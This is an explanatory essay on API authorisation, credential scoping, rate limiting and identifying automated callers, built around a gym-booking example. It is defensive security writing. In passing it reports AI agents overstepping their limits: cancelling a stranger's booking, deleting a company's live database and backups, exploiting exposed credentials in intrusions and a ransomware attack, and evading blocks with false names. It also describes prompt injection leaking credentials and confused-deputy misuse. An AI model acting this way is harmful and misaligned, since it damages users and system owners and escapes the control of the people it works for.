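- Requests may go around it. A nightly job or a second service may reach the same records by another route. A chapter on authorisation from the technical publisher Manning therefore insists that in a distributed system each service enforces access itself and never trusts a check made upstream.
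- One mistake affects everything. A wrong rule is wrong on every endpoint that uses it, and a flaw in a third-party library can open all of them at once.
- It may stop working. If the enforcement point can't reach its rules, the program has to refuse everyone or admit everyone. Refusing is safer but leaves members unable to cancel, so developers under pressure may choose the other. OWASP's 2025 list of web risks has a new category for mishandled errors, which includes programs that "fail open" in this way.

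The same OWASP cheat sheet also tells developers not to depend on any single component for access control. They can follow both pieces of advice by splitting the checks. A central point can refuse requests by default and check whether the caller may use the function, while the database command can include the ownership condition. A mistake in one of them then doesn't necessarily expose somebody else's booking.

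### Roles, attributes and relationships

The repaired cancellation code lets members cancel only their own reservations, but a real gym needs exceptions. A receptionist has to be able to cancel for a member who phones in, and a parent for a child. The supplier probably also serves many gyms, so a receptionist at one must not be able to cancel reservations at another. Developers use three main models to write such rules.

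Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, such as member or receptionist, and each person gets the permissions of their roles. Inetimi (2024), writing for the authorisation-software company Cerbos, points out that this is easy to understand and manage, because when someone changes jobs, only their role has to change. Its weakness is that a rule such as "members may cancel reservations" doesn't specify whose reservations. Developers who add roles to make such distinctions, for example a receptionist role for each gym, end up with a very long list. OWASP calls this role explosion, and adds that developers easily miss role checks or get them wrong once there are many of them.

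Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request by checking facts about the caller, the object and the circumstances. A rule might allow a receptionist's request only if the reservation is at the receptionist's gym, the receptionist is on shift and the class has not started. Such rules can cover everything in the gym example, but they depend on the facts being right and on every part of the software recording them the same way. If the booking service stores a gym's number and the staff service stores its name, the comparison fails. A carelessly written rule may also treat two missing values as a match.

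Relationship-based access control decides access from links such as those between a member and the reservation they made, or a parent and the child they are responsible for. It suits sharing and delegation well, but the links change, and a copy inside a caller's token can be out of date by the time the server reads it. Keeping the links in one central store avoids stale copies, but if that store fails, every access decision is affected. The Manning chapter also describes this trade-off.

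OWASP prefers attributes and relationships to roles for most applications, arguing that roles stop being simple as a system grows. This is convincing for a supplier with hundreds of gyms as customers, but a single gym with two kinds of user could reasonably keep its two roles and add an ownership condition. The choice among these three models matters less than whether the check runs at all, since the gym's cancellation flaw could occur under any of them.

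### How common the flaws are

OWASP maintains one list of risks for web applications and another for APIs, and access control comes first on both. Broken access control also led the previous web edition, in 2021. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on test data for over 2.8 million applications, most of it from companies that sell security products or testing. Tanner sets the figures for broken access control in the two editions side by side:

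| Measure | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of weakness in the category | 34 | 40 |
| Average share of tested applications found to have a weakness | 3.81% | 3.74% |
| Highest such share | 55.97% | 20.15% |
| Average share of applications tested for a weakness | 47.72% | 42.93% |
| Highest such share | 94.55% | 100% |

People often misread the bottom row. Tanner traced the 100% figure to the share of applications that the most thorough contributor had tested for broken access control, not the share that failed. OWASP's own 2025 page on the category opens by stating that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control, and Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* repeated the sentence, calling it "truly astounding".

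OWASP collected data separately for each of the 40 weaknesses, and under Tanner's definitions the 3.74% figure is the average of those separate rates. OWASP's introduction gives 3.73% and describes it as the share of applications with one or more of the weaknesses. If the figure is an average, that share is probably a good deal higher, and the published averages aren't enough to calculate it. The figure alone also doesn't explain the ranking, which takes into account how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm results. Cryptographic failures came fourth despite a slightly higher average, 3.80%.

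The true rate of missing ownership checks could be higher or lower than the headline number. That number covers the whole category, which also includes path traversal, in which a caller gets a server to open files outside the intended folder, and several other weaknesses. But OWASP acknowledges that its data is largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and automated tools are poor at recognising when a successful response should have been a refusal.

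The API list describes the gym's flaw more exactly but is based on less data. Its latest edition is from 2023, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*. It ranks broken object-level authorisation first, the property-level flaw third and the function-level flaw fifth. In August 2022, *Call for Data* (Shkedy, 2022) asked companies to contribute data, which the project had not done before. Too few responded for a useful statistical analysis, as Invicti's *OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* reports, so the ranking is based on its compilers' judgement.

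Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion but doesn't give a rate. CISA (2023), the US cyber security agency, said when releasing its joint advisory with Australia that attackers frequently exploit these flaws and have compromised the personal, financial and health information of millions of people. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023) attributes this to the flaws being common, hard to prevent outside the development process, and open to abuse at scale. This evidence is enough to justify checking every endpoint, but it doesn't support Proton's stronger claim that most systems get object-level authorisation wrong.

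### When the caller has permission

A correct permission check can't stop an authorised caller from doing harm. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in systems with remote users is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. Agents make such harm more likely. *Issue 270*, summarising an article by Facundo Fernandez, warns that an agent with a valid API token and vague instructions might leak data or take sensitive actions without malice, by following what looks like a logical series of steps.

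Bird had no permission to cancel a stranger's place at the gym, and the software failed to enforce that, so the objection doesn't apply there. Other cases look like authorised harm because nobody wrote a rule against them. For example, an agent might book all 20 places in a class for one member, to be sure of getting one. Each booking is allowed by itself. With a limit of one place per member per class, the server would refuse the second request, and it has the information it needs to enforce that limit.

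But these rules can't tell whether the user wanted the action. Suppose Bird's agent had cancelled his own Thursday class to make room for one on Tuesday, and he had wanted both. The caller, the action, the object and the state would all have been in order, so the server would have allowed the cancellation. The server could ask the agent to state its user's purpose, but it couldn't verify the answer. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has published a separate Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems, which may help the people who build and run agents, but an endpoint's owner can't count on callers to follow it.

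The objection therefore holds in a limited set of cases, where an agent misuses permissions that its user really has. Giving the agent a narrower credential can make these cases less common. For those that remain, the endpoint's owner can make mistakes easy to reverse.

### Holds, confirmation and undo

The simplest measure is to stop deleting records straight away. When a member cancels, the server marks the reservation as cancelled and keeps the record, including its position in the queue. It then holds the place for, say, ten minutes before offering it to the next person. During the hold, the member can undo the cancellation and get the same position back. The stranger at Bird's gym could have got the place back this way.

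Undoing a cancellation needs its own permission check. A dedicated undo operation lets the reservation's owner, or the staff member who cancelled it, reverse only that cancellation within the time limit. It does not give anyone a general right to add other people to a waitlist. The server should also tell the owner about the cancellation immediately, because the owner has the most reason to reverse it.

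A ten-minute hold on a place may leave it empty if the class starts in five minutes, so the hold should shorten as the class approaches. Holds can be longer for more valuable things. A company deleting a live database and its backups, as PocketOS's agent did in nine seconds, could easily wait a day or a week before the deletion became final.

A server can require confirmation before it acts. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of rule a "prescript", which a caller must follow before getting access and which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Web pages usually show an "Are you sure?" box, but an agent calling the API never sees it, so the server has to enforce the step. It can answer the first request with a description of what would happen and a one-time code, and act only when a second request returns the code. The first request also serves as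 a dry run, which Bird's agent skipped.

But an agent can return the code itself within a second. The confirmation step still helps, because the model receives a plain statement such as "this will cancel your place in Thursday's class" and may stop. If the owner wants a human to decide, the confirmation has to go somewhere the agent can't reach. Email is a poor choice, since Bird's agent was already managing his email. A phone prompt that the member must approve with a fingerprint is better. People who get too many of these prompts approve them without reading, so they are best kept for actions that can't be undone.

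A server can't take back data, such as somebody's health record, once it has sent it to an authorised caller. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described controls that would follow information after its release as "putting strings on information", and found that systems offering them were rare and incomplete. When an agent may read data but shouldn't pass it on, the owner's best protection is to send less of it.

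## Limiting what a credential can reach

A permission check determines what a caller may do, but the server identifies the caller by a credential. The server treats anyone who presents a receptionist's token as the receptionist. Even if the check works correctly, an intruder with that token could cancel every booking at the gym.

Programs hold credentials too, and these often permit far more than a user's. Suppose the gym's software supplier runs a worker, a small background program that emails members the day before a class. The worker logs in to the database with a password. An intruder who takes over the worker can use that password to change bookings directly in the database, bypassing the checks in the API's code. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent relied mostly on exposed service credentials once it could run code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous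 Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a component is everything an intruder can reach after taking it over. For a component *c*, let *K(c)* be the credentials that code running there can read. Each credential *k* permits a set of actions on certain objects, *P(k)*, and stays valid for a time *T(k)*. The blast radius is then the union

*B(c) = ⋃ P(k) × T(k), over every k in K(c)*

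If one of those credentials opens a store containing others, the others belong in *K(c)* as well, and so on until no new ones turn up. This step is easy to forget when estimating the damage. An article published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a ransomware attack in June 2026 in which an AI agent broke into an unpatched Langflow server, then collected API keys for four AI services and credentials for five cloud platforms.

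The owner can limit the damage from a compromise by leaving fewer credentials within reach of each component, giving each credential fewer permissions, and making it expire sooner.

### A password and a token compared

The figures in this example are invented. The supplier's database has 40 tables, including members, payments and bookings. In the first design, the reminder worker has a permanent password that lets it read and change all of them. In the second, a separate server called an issuer gives the worker a new token every 15 minutes, and the token only lets it read the table of tomorrow's reminders. An intruder gets in, and the supplier discovers the break-in 20 days later.

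| What the intruder has | What it opens | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the password | Reading and changing all 40 tables | 20 days, until the supplier changes the password |
| A copy of one token | Reading one table | At most 15 minutes |
| Control of the worker that receives the tokens | Reading one table | 20 days, with a fresh token every 15 minutes |

The token's short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works, but an intruder who stays inside the worker receives each new token as it arrives.

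Even if an agent has only a copy of the credential, 15 minutes gives it plenty of time. If the table has 60,000 rows and the agent reads 1,000 a second, it can read the whole table in one minute. The expiry then protects only the reminders that the supplier adds on later days. The narrow permission protects the other 39 tables however fast the agent works, so an owner who can make only one of these changes should usually narrow the permission. A small supplier can do that without running an issuer, by giving the worker its own database account that can read only one table.

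The second design also depends on the issuer refusing requests for anything else. If the worker can get a token for any table by requesting it, its blast radius is still 40 tables.

### Scope, audience and lifetime

An issuer usually signs its tokens cryptographically so that other servers can check that they are genuine. The token lists its scopes, the kinds of operation it permits, and its audience, the server it is meant for. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, requires servers to reject any token with a missing or incorrect audience. It also recommends an immediate security alert when one arrives, since a token at the wrong server is a fairly good sign of theft or a serious mistake.

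Someone who steals a token can still use it at the intended server to do everything its scopes allow. Scopes are often crude. "Change bookings" may cover every booking the caller can see, when the task needs only one. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, points to a newer specification called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request more exact permissions. A gym could use it to issue a token that only allows booking one place in Thursday's class.

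Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, and suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Short lifetimes are useful because signed tokens are hard to cancel. A server can quickly check a token's signature by itself, but that check doesn't show whether the issuer has since withdrawn the token. Checking each request with a central server makes cancellation immediate, but adds work and another point of failure.

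Many systems compromise by using two tokens. The program presents a short-lived access token to the API and keeps a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges with the issuer for new access tokens. The issuer can cut the program off by refusing the next exchange. A stolen access token works for only minutes, but a stolen refresh token may work for months if nobody notices. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, attributes the breach of Salesloft's Drift, a sales chat product, to tokens that stayed active for months after the work they were issued for had ended. The breach affected more than 700 organisations. Kolhe leads product strategy for agents at Okta, which sells identity software, but the lesson about leftover tokens applies whether or not an organisation buys such software.

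Expiry is most useful for credentials that people leave where an agent might later find them. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a token that lasted an hour would probably have expired by then. If the token is fresh, no practical lifetime is short enough to stop an agent that fast.

### Tying a token to its holder

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A bound token works only with a secret key that the client never sends.

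DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) ties a token to a key held by the client. The client creates a private and a public key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the HTTP method, the URL, the time and a unique ID. The server checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint and that the statement matches the request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key.

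Mutual TLS does a similar job in the encrypted connection itself. In an ordinary secure connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS the client does too, and the server accepts a token only over a connection that uses the certificate tied to that token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by engineers at OpenAI, Okta and four other companies, notes that proxies and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and open another. The server behind them then no longer sees the client's certificate directly, but it still receives a DPoP signature, which travels with the request.

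A token bound to a key is nearly useless without that key, but a thief can take both if they are stored in the same folder. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, but an intruder running code on the machine can still use the chip to sign. The intruder must then keep working from the owner's system, where the owner has a chance to notice the activity and stop it.

### Passing authority between services

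A single booking may involve several services, such as one that takes the request, one that charges the card and one that sends the confirmation. The easiest design forwards the member's token to each service, which lets any of them do anything the member can do. Kasselman and colleagues call this design an anti-pattern.

With token exchange, the first service sends the token to the issuer and receives a narrower one for the next service. A transaction token also fixes details such as the amount. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a crash dump and uses it to start a new payment for a larger sum. With a transaction token, the server would refuse the changed amount. The attacker might still be able to repeat the original transaction before the token expired, unless the service checks for duplicates. Someone who controls the first service can do more,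 because every member's token passes through it. Exchange protects the later services, so the first one deserves the most careful protection.

### Workload identity

A program needs a credential to get its first token. Developers have long stored a password or API key for this purpose in a configuration file, and NIST warns that such keys turn up unprotected in those files and in logs. OpenAI's agents found exposed keys like these while looking for the FBI's crime statistics.

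Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. When the reminder worker starts, the platform running it checks facts such as which machine it is on and which version of the software was deployed. If these match the owner's policy, the platform gives the worker a short-lived credential and renews it automatically. SPIFFE, an established open standard, works this way. There is no permanent key for a developer to paste into a public page by mistake, and a copied credential soon expires. However, code that an intruder runs inside the worker may still pass as the worker and receive valid credentials.

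For agents, Kasselman and colleagues add the rule that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The harness attaches them to requests after the model has chosen an action. If the model could read them, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page could cause it to reveal them. The model can still choose a harmful request, which the harness would send with a valid credential.

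### Network origin and segmentation

The server can also check where a request comes from. If the reminder worker always runs in one data centre, the server can reject its token when it arrives from a home connection abroad. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend registering devices or network addresses for this check, and more generally advise against granting access only because a token is valid. A stolen token then fails outside the registered network but still works inside it, where an intruder who has taken over a server already is. Requests from inside addresses should therefore still have to pass the other checks. The method also doesn't suit members' phones, which change networks several times a day.

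Segmentation limits which components can connect to each other. The reminder worker needs to reach only one database and an email service, so the network blocks its connections to payments. ASD and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical support system in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them. With segmentation, a billing credential found on the scheduling component would not work from there. The attacker could still use it from any machine with a route to billing, and could still abuse the connections the scheduling component needs for its job.

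### An assistant with its user's login

When a member logs in, the server gives the browser a session credential that identifies the member on every later request. An agent with that credential, or with the password, can do whatever the member can. On a gym's website, this might include changing the contact email, reading payment history and ending the membership. NIST reports that sharing one's own credentials with an agent has quickly become common. The server's records then can't show whether the person or the agent took an action.

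Delegation gives the assistant a credential of its own. In OAuth 2.0, the widely used framework for this, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. The assistant sends the member to the gym's authorisation server with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The member logs in there, so the assistant never sees the password, and approves the list.
3. The server sends the assistant a one-time code.
4. The assistant proves its own identity and trades the code for an access token, which names both the assistant and the member.

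The token should permit only what the member may do and has also delegated:

*P(token) = P(member) ∩ D*

where *D* is the set of approved permissions. The member can withdraw the token without changing a password, and the gym can record which actions came from the assistant.

If Bird's agent in Melbourne had held a token limited to booking, and the software had enforced that scope, the server would have refused to cancel the stranger's place despite the missing ownership check. But many members would want an assistant to cancel classes for them, and a token that allowed this would have left the same flaw exposed. Delegation limits the damage from a missing check only when the delegated scopes happen to exclude the flawed operation.

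Delegation also depends on the user choosing it. Agents operating a web browser bypass API-based authorisation controls altogether, South (2025) notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. These agents click through pages in the user's own session. Binding that session to the user's device would stop a thief from copying it to another computer, but it would not stop an agent already in the browser on that device. Suppliers can make delegation more attractive by offering an API that works better for agents than the web page does. A supplier that offers no API leaves its members little choice but to share their login.

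Consent requests have the same weakness as confirmation prompts, and South expects users to face thousands of them. Asking once for broad permission avoids the interruptions but gives up least privilege. A gym can offer a few bundles of permissions, such as "book and cancel my own classes", and require separate approval to end a membership.

A workplace agent may take instructions from several people and have more permissions than any of them. ASD and its partners describe a company that grants a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then use the agent to approve payments, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted agent made the requests. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. The remedy is to check the permissions of whoever instructed the agent as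 well as the agent's own. South found no popular protocol for agents that serve a group of people with different permissions, and no clear mechanism for reducing authority each time one agent passes work to another.

### Where the standards stand

The building blocks exist, but most of the documents that would combine them for agents are drafts. Kasselman and colleagues wrote theirs for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group adopted the proposal, and by September 2026 a new working-group draft had replaced the July version. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a separate draft from July, proposes a way to combine OAuth extensions that record evidence of the user's consent and carry delegated authority through several agents.

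In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on agent identity and authorisation. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November. The notice describes a demonstration of agent identification and authorisation as still being planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more.

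Industry groups are working on the same questions, including the OpenID Foundation in *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, both from March 2026. South warns that without such work, vendors may build incompatible identity systems, each with its own weaknesses.

A supplier can offer its own members delegated tokens before this work is finished. South considers OAuth adequate where one organisation controls both the accounts and the resources. The unfinished work matters more for agents that operate across companies, and for servers that need to identify whose agent is calling when the user has handed over a login. NIST describes work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity as still in its early phases.

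### How common standing privilege is

Standing privilege is access that remains active when nobody is using it. Just-in-time access grants a permission when a task requires it and removes it afterwards. The available figures on adoption come from vendors of access-management products. O'Reilly's article reports a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 US security practitioners, in which only 1% had fully implemented just-in-time privileged access and 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on. Delinea found that 34% of organisations used long-lived credentials and 16% used just-in-time authorisation.

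The 1% figure tells us little, because few organisations would meet the standard of "fully implemented" for any security measure. The 91% figure is more informative, but it is the respondents' own estimate, and the vendor has a reason to publish a high one. None of these surveys measured actual permissions. The incidents at least show that attackers find long-lived credentials useful. In the June ransomware attack, the human operator gave the agent root credentials (which allow full control of a system) from an earlier breach.

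Delinea also asked organisations why standing access persists. In its survey, 74% considered it necessary for the uptime they are expected to provide, and 59% said they had no viable alternative. Delinea sells an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in the second figure being high, but the worry about uptime is reasonable.

### What the limits cost

A permanent password keeps working when the rest of the security system is down, but a short-lived token soon expires if it can't be renewed. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. It does prevent outages caused by forgotten renewal dates, but it also makes every worker depend on the issuer. If tokens last 15 minutes and workers renew them after ten, an issuer failure stops the first workers after five minutes and all of them within 15. One-hour tokens renewed after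 30 minutes would give engineers at least half an hour to repair the issuer before any worker stops. A fast agent can copy all of a small table within either lifetime, so the longer one may well be better for a token that can only read one such table.

Narrowing permissions also means there are more of them to maintain. A supplier with 50 services, each of which calls six others for four operations each, has 1,200 permissions. If one is too narrow, a feature breaks and an engineer widens it, perhaps in a hurry, so permissions tend to grow. The company in ASD's purchasing example had reviewed its agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Owners can record which permissions each component uses over a few months and remove the rest, but they have to check for jobs that run once a year, whose permissions may look unused.

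The most serious risk is theft of the issuer's signing key. An attacker who has the key can create a token for any caller, with any scope and lifetime, and bind it to the attacker's own key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which foreign actors used a signing key stolen from a cloud provider's commercial service. The provider's government email systems should have rejected tokens signed with that key but accepted them, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

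To contain such a theft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid call for each customer or group of customers to have its own key, and for servers to check that a key is valid for their own environment. They recommend replacing keys at least every 30 days if many customers share them, every three months if they serve a single customer, and every year if they are kept on an organisation's own premises. An agent can do a lot of harm in 30 days, so for all but low-risk systems they also require hardware protection that makes the key hard to copy. An intruder who controls the issuer may still be able to use the hardware to sign false tokens.

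A server can detect some forgeries by fetching each token directly from the issuer, which has no record of a token that somebody else made with a stolen key. Each request then depends on a central server, which signed tokens were meant to avoid. This check makes sense before deleting a customer's database, where a short delay or an occasional refusal does little harm, but probably not before showing tomorrow's class times.

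## Identifying and limiting automated callers

A narrow token restricts which operations a caller can use, but not how often it can use them. If the token lets a member look up a booking by its number, the member's agent can also look up 10,000 numbers in a row, unless the server limits how many requests it will accept. Such a limit works on both people and programs. An owner who wants to give agents their own limits or turn them away also needs a way to recognise them, which is much harder.

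### The token bucket

One common limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are just a count and have nothing to do with access tokens. The server keeps a bucket for each caller, which holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In *t* seconds, one caller can therefore send at most

*N(t) = b + rt*

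requests. The capacity *b* leaves room for short bursts, such as an app loading several things as it opens, while *r* sets the long-run pace.

Suppose the gym's supplier chooses *b* = 20 and *r* = 1 per second, and an agent tries 10,000 consecutive reservation numbers. The first 20 requests go through at once, and the other 9,980 take 9,980 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. But the limit applies separately to each identity, meaning whatever the server counts requests by, such as a network address or an account. An agent with 500 identities can send 20 requests from each without waiting for a refill.

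Tightening the settings has limited effect when a caller uses many identities. With *b* = 5 and one new token a minute, a single identity would need about a week, but 500 identities would need only 15 minutes. A patient agent can also send many requests without exceeding the limit. Break-ins in the October campaign that Reuters described typically took about 23 hours, and under the first setting one identity could send almost 83,000 requests in that time.

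### What to count

Counting requests by network address is easy, but attackers can rent more addresses cheaply, and hundreds of honest people may share one in an office or on a mobile network. Counting by account works better if accounts cost money. For example, if each account required a gym membership at $50 a month, 500 accounts would cost an attacker $25,000 a month. If anyone can sign up for free, extra accounts cost very little.

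A limit on requests per object catches many callers targeting one record, such as by guessing the same member's PIN from different addresses, but it misses an agent that tries each reservation number once. A stranger can also use up the allowance and lock out the record's owner.

The most useful limits apply to business actions, such as cancelling a booking. A member who may hold five bookings at a time has little reason to cancel more than ten times a day. Without a limit, 500 accounts could try 10,000 booking numbers at once. With a quota of ten attempted cancellations per account per day, they would not finish until the second day, which gives the supplier time to react. The quota has to include refused attempts, since most of a prober's requests fail.

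Rate limits often fail for two reasons. A single GraphQL request can contain many operations, so the server should count operations instead of requests. And if ten servers share the traffic but each tracks usage separately, a caller may get ten times the intended allowance.

None of these measures would have saved the stranger's place at Bird's gym, because the agent needed to make only one cancellation. When a permission check is missing, a rate limit reduces how many people lose their places before someone adds the check.

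### Guessing identifiers

Rate limits matter most when identifiers are easy to guess. With random 128-bit identifiers, guessing is hopeless even without a limit. If a million of them are valid and an agent makes a billion attempts, the chance of at least one hit is about

*10⁶ × 10⁹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴*

or three in a trillion trillion. This assumes that the identifiers really are random. Some 128-bit formats include the time of creation, which leaves fewer bits to guess.

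Identifiers also leak, for example when a website passes its page addresses to an analytics company or someone submits such an address to urlquery.net, which keeps public records. An agent that has collected a valid identifier needs only one request, which any sensible rate limit would allow.

### Declared names and robots.txt

Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots had passed half of web traffic, more than a year earlier than Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March. Sources differ on when this happened, since an industry estimate put bots at 51% in 2024.

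The simplest sign of an agent is its user-agent string, text in which the calling software names itself. Many sites act on this string, although it doesn't prove what the caller is, because the caller can write any name there. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites with clients that differed only in the name they declared. The table shows how many sites refused the client under each name after accepting it as Chrome.

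| Declared name | Sites refusing it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for Claude's users) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for ChatGPT's users) | 21.2% |
| python-requests (a common programming tool) | 23.1% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% |

An agent with an invented name got into more sites than one that truthfully identified itself as ChatGPT-User. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals a client received when using AI names disappeared when it claimed to be Chrome. Blocking by name mostly stops agents that identify themselves truthfully, and it gives other agents a reason to use false names.

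Some agents don't identify themselves as AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six used browser-like names and ordinary home or local connections.

A server can check a caller's declared name against the network addresses that the vendor publishes. Chen and colleagues tested 180 pages that had blocked their own client when it used the name Claude-User. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of those pages, so many of the blocks were evidently aimed at impostors. But an address check can't verify an agent running on its user's laptop, because the agent connects from the user's home network.

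Sites can also publish a robots.txt file listing which pages automated visitors may fetch, but the server doesn't enforce it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as the rules got stricter. According to the blog No Hacks, Google doesn't treat the file as binding on its Google-Agent because a user starts each visit.

A site's robots.txt often doesn't match how the site treats AI fetchers. Chen and colleagues found that 62% of the sites whose robots.txt barred an AI fetcher served it anyway, and 88% of the refusals came from sites whose file did not bar the fetcher. Cloudflare and Akamai, which relay and filter traffic for many sites, stood in front of 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals, so some owners may be turning agents away without having decided to.

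### Signed requests

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, applies an existing method called HTTP Message Signatures to automated callers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current working draft. The steps are roughly these:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address.
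2. For each request, the agent signs selected parts with the private key and adds the address where the public key can be found.
3. The server fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later requests, and checks the signature and its expiry time.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed those parts. Meunier and Major note that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised. An operator that gets a bad reputation can move to a new web address and start again. The scheme is meant for honest callers that want sites to recognise them.

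At a minimum, the signature covers the site's name, the key's address and some details such as the expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. If it covers only these, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The agent can prevent this by also signing the method and path, but in a GraphQL API like the gym's, "book" and "cancel" usually share both and differ in the request body. The signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest of it. An owner should require that digest before relying on a signature for a cancellation, and should accept each signature only once.

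Adoption of request signing is growing from a low base. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that some of Google-Agent's requests are signed, and advises sites to keep checking addresses and names as well. CHEQ, a security vendor, reports that Amazon has added signing to its browser service for agents and that signed agents qualify for higher rate limits on the shopping platform Shopify. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that many agents still don't sign their requests, including Perplexity's Comet and even OpenAI's Atlas browser.

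A signature identifies an operator, which may serve millions of people. If a gym's server applied one shared rate limit to all ChatGPT Agent requests, one member's busy agent could use up everyone's allowance, so the server still has to count requests by member account. On sites without accounts, limiting each user separately is harder without tracking people. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites admit wanted agents and limit their request rate without tying a request to a specific sender.

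### CAPTCHAs and device attestation

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Passing one doesn't prove that the caller is a person, because someone or something else may have solved it. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial solving services, which charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles. All seven passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial. At those prices, solving one puzzle for each of the 10,000 reservation numbers would cost an attacker between $1 and $50.

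General-purpose agents are less reliable. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Bird's agent, did best, solving 90%. For eight of the types, the test could also check for a plausible sequence of clicks and drags. With that check, Claude Opus 4.6's success on those types fell from 88% to 24%, and the highest score by any model was 45%. These models are several releases old, so current ones probably do better.

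Many sites have moved to checks without a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides which scores to accept. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of the bot defences that Ousat and colleagues detected on popular sites' landing pages. The solving services did much worse against it, passing 23% of the time on average. But agents using an established account in a real browser passed in every run they completed. A member's assistant working in the member's own browser already has such an account, and an attacker who obtains one can reuse it.

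In device attestation, the phone's hardware or operating system helps produce a signed statement that a request comes from a genuine device, and often from an unmodified copy of the app. This makes it difficult to run thousands of fake phones on a rented server. It doesn't show that a person is holding the phone, so an agent operating the real app on its user's phone would pass. It also shuts out members who use a web browser or an altered phone, unless the supplier gives them another way in. Ousat and colleagues recommend attestation because an attacker can't easily move it between devices, but they did not test it or measure how many services require it.

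### Behavioural scoring

Agents that operate a web page still don't move the pointer or type the way people do. Wang and colleagues had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site. The students' pointers moved continuously across the screen, while the agents' jumped straight to the spot they clicked. Some agents pasted whole passages of text, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

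A classifier trained on this behaviour distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1). The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task not included in its training, but adding browser details such as fonts and screen size raised it above 0.93. Existing products did worse on the same site. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

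AI agents are hard to identify partly because many detectors have only two categories, human and bot. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that one such classifier mistook 39.1% of AI agents for humans. Adding a separate category for agents removed the error on a controlled benchmark. However, the classifier detected traces of browser-automation software, so a developer who changed that software could weaken the signal.

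Detection can also be too slow. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy with browser details included, and about three minutes without them. An agent can cancel a booking well before that. If an agent calls the API directly, there is no pointer or keyboard activity to observe, so the server must rely on signs in the requests themselves, such as the unusual speed and systematic enumeration that Proton lists. Judging those signs depends on good logs.

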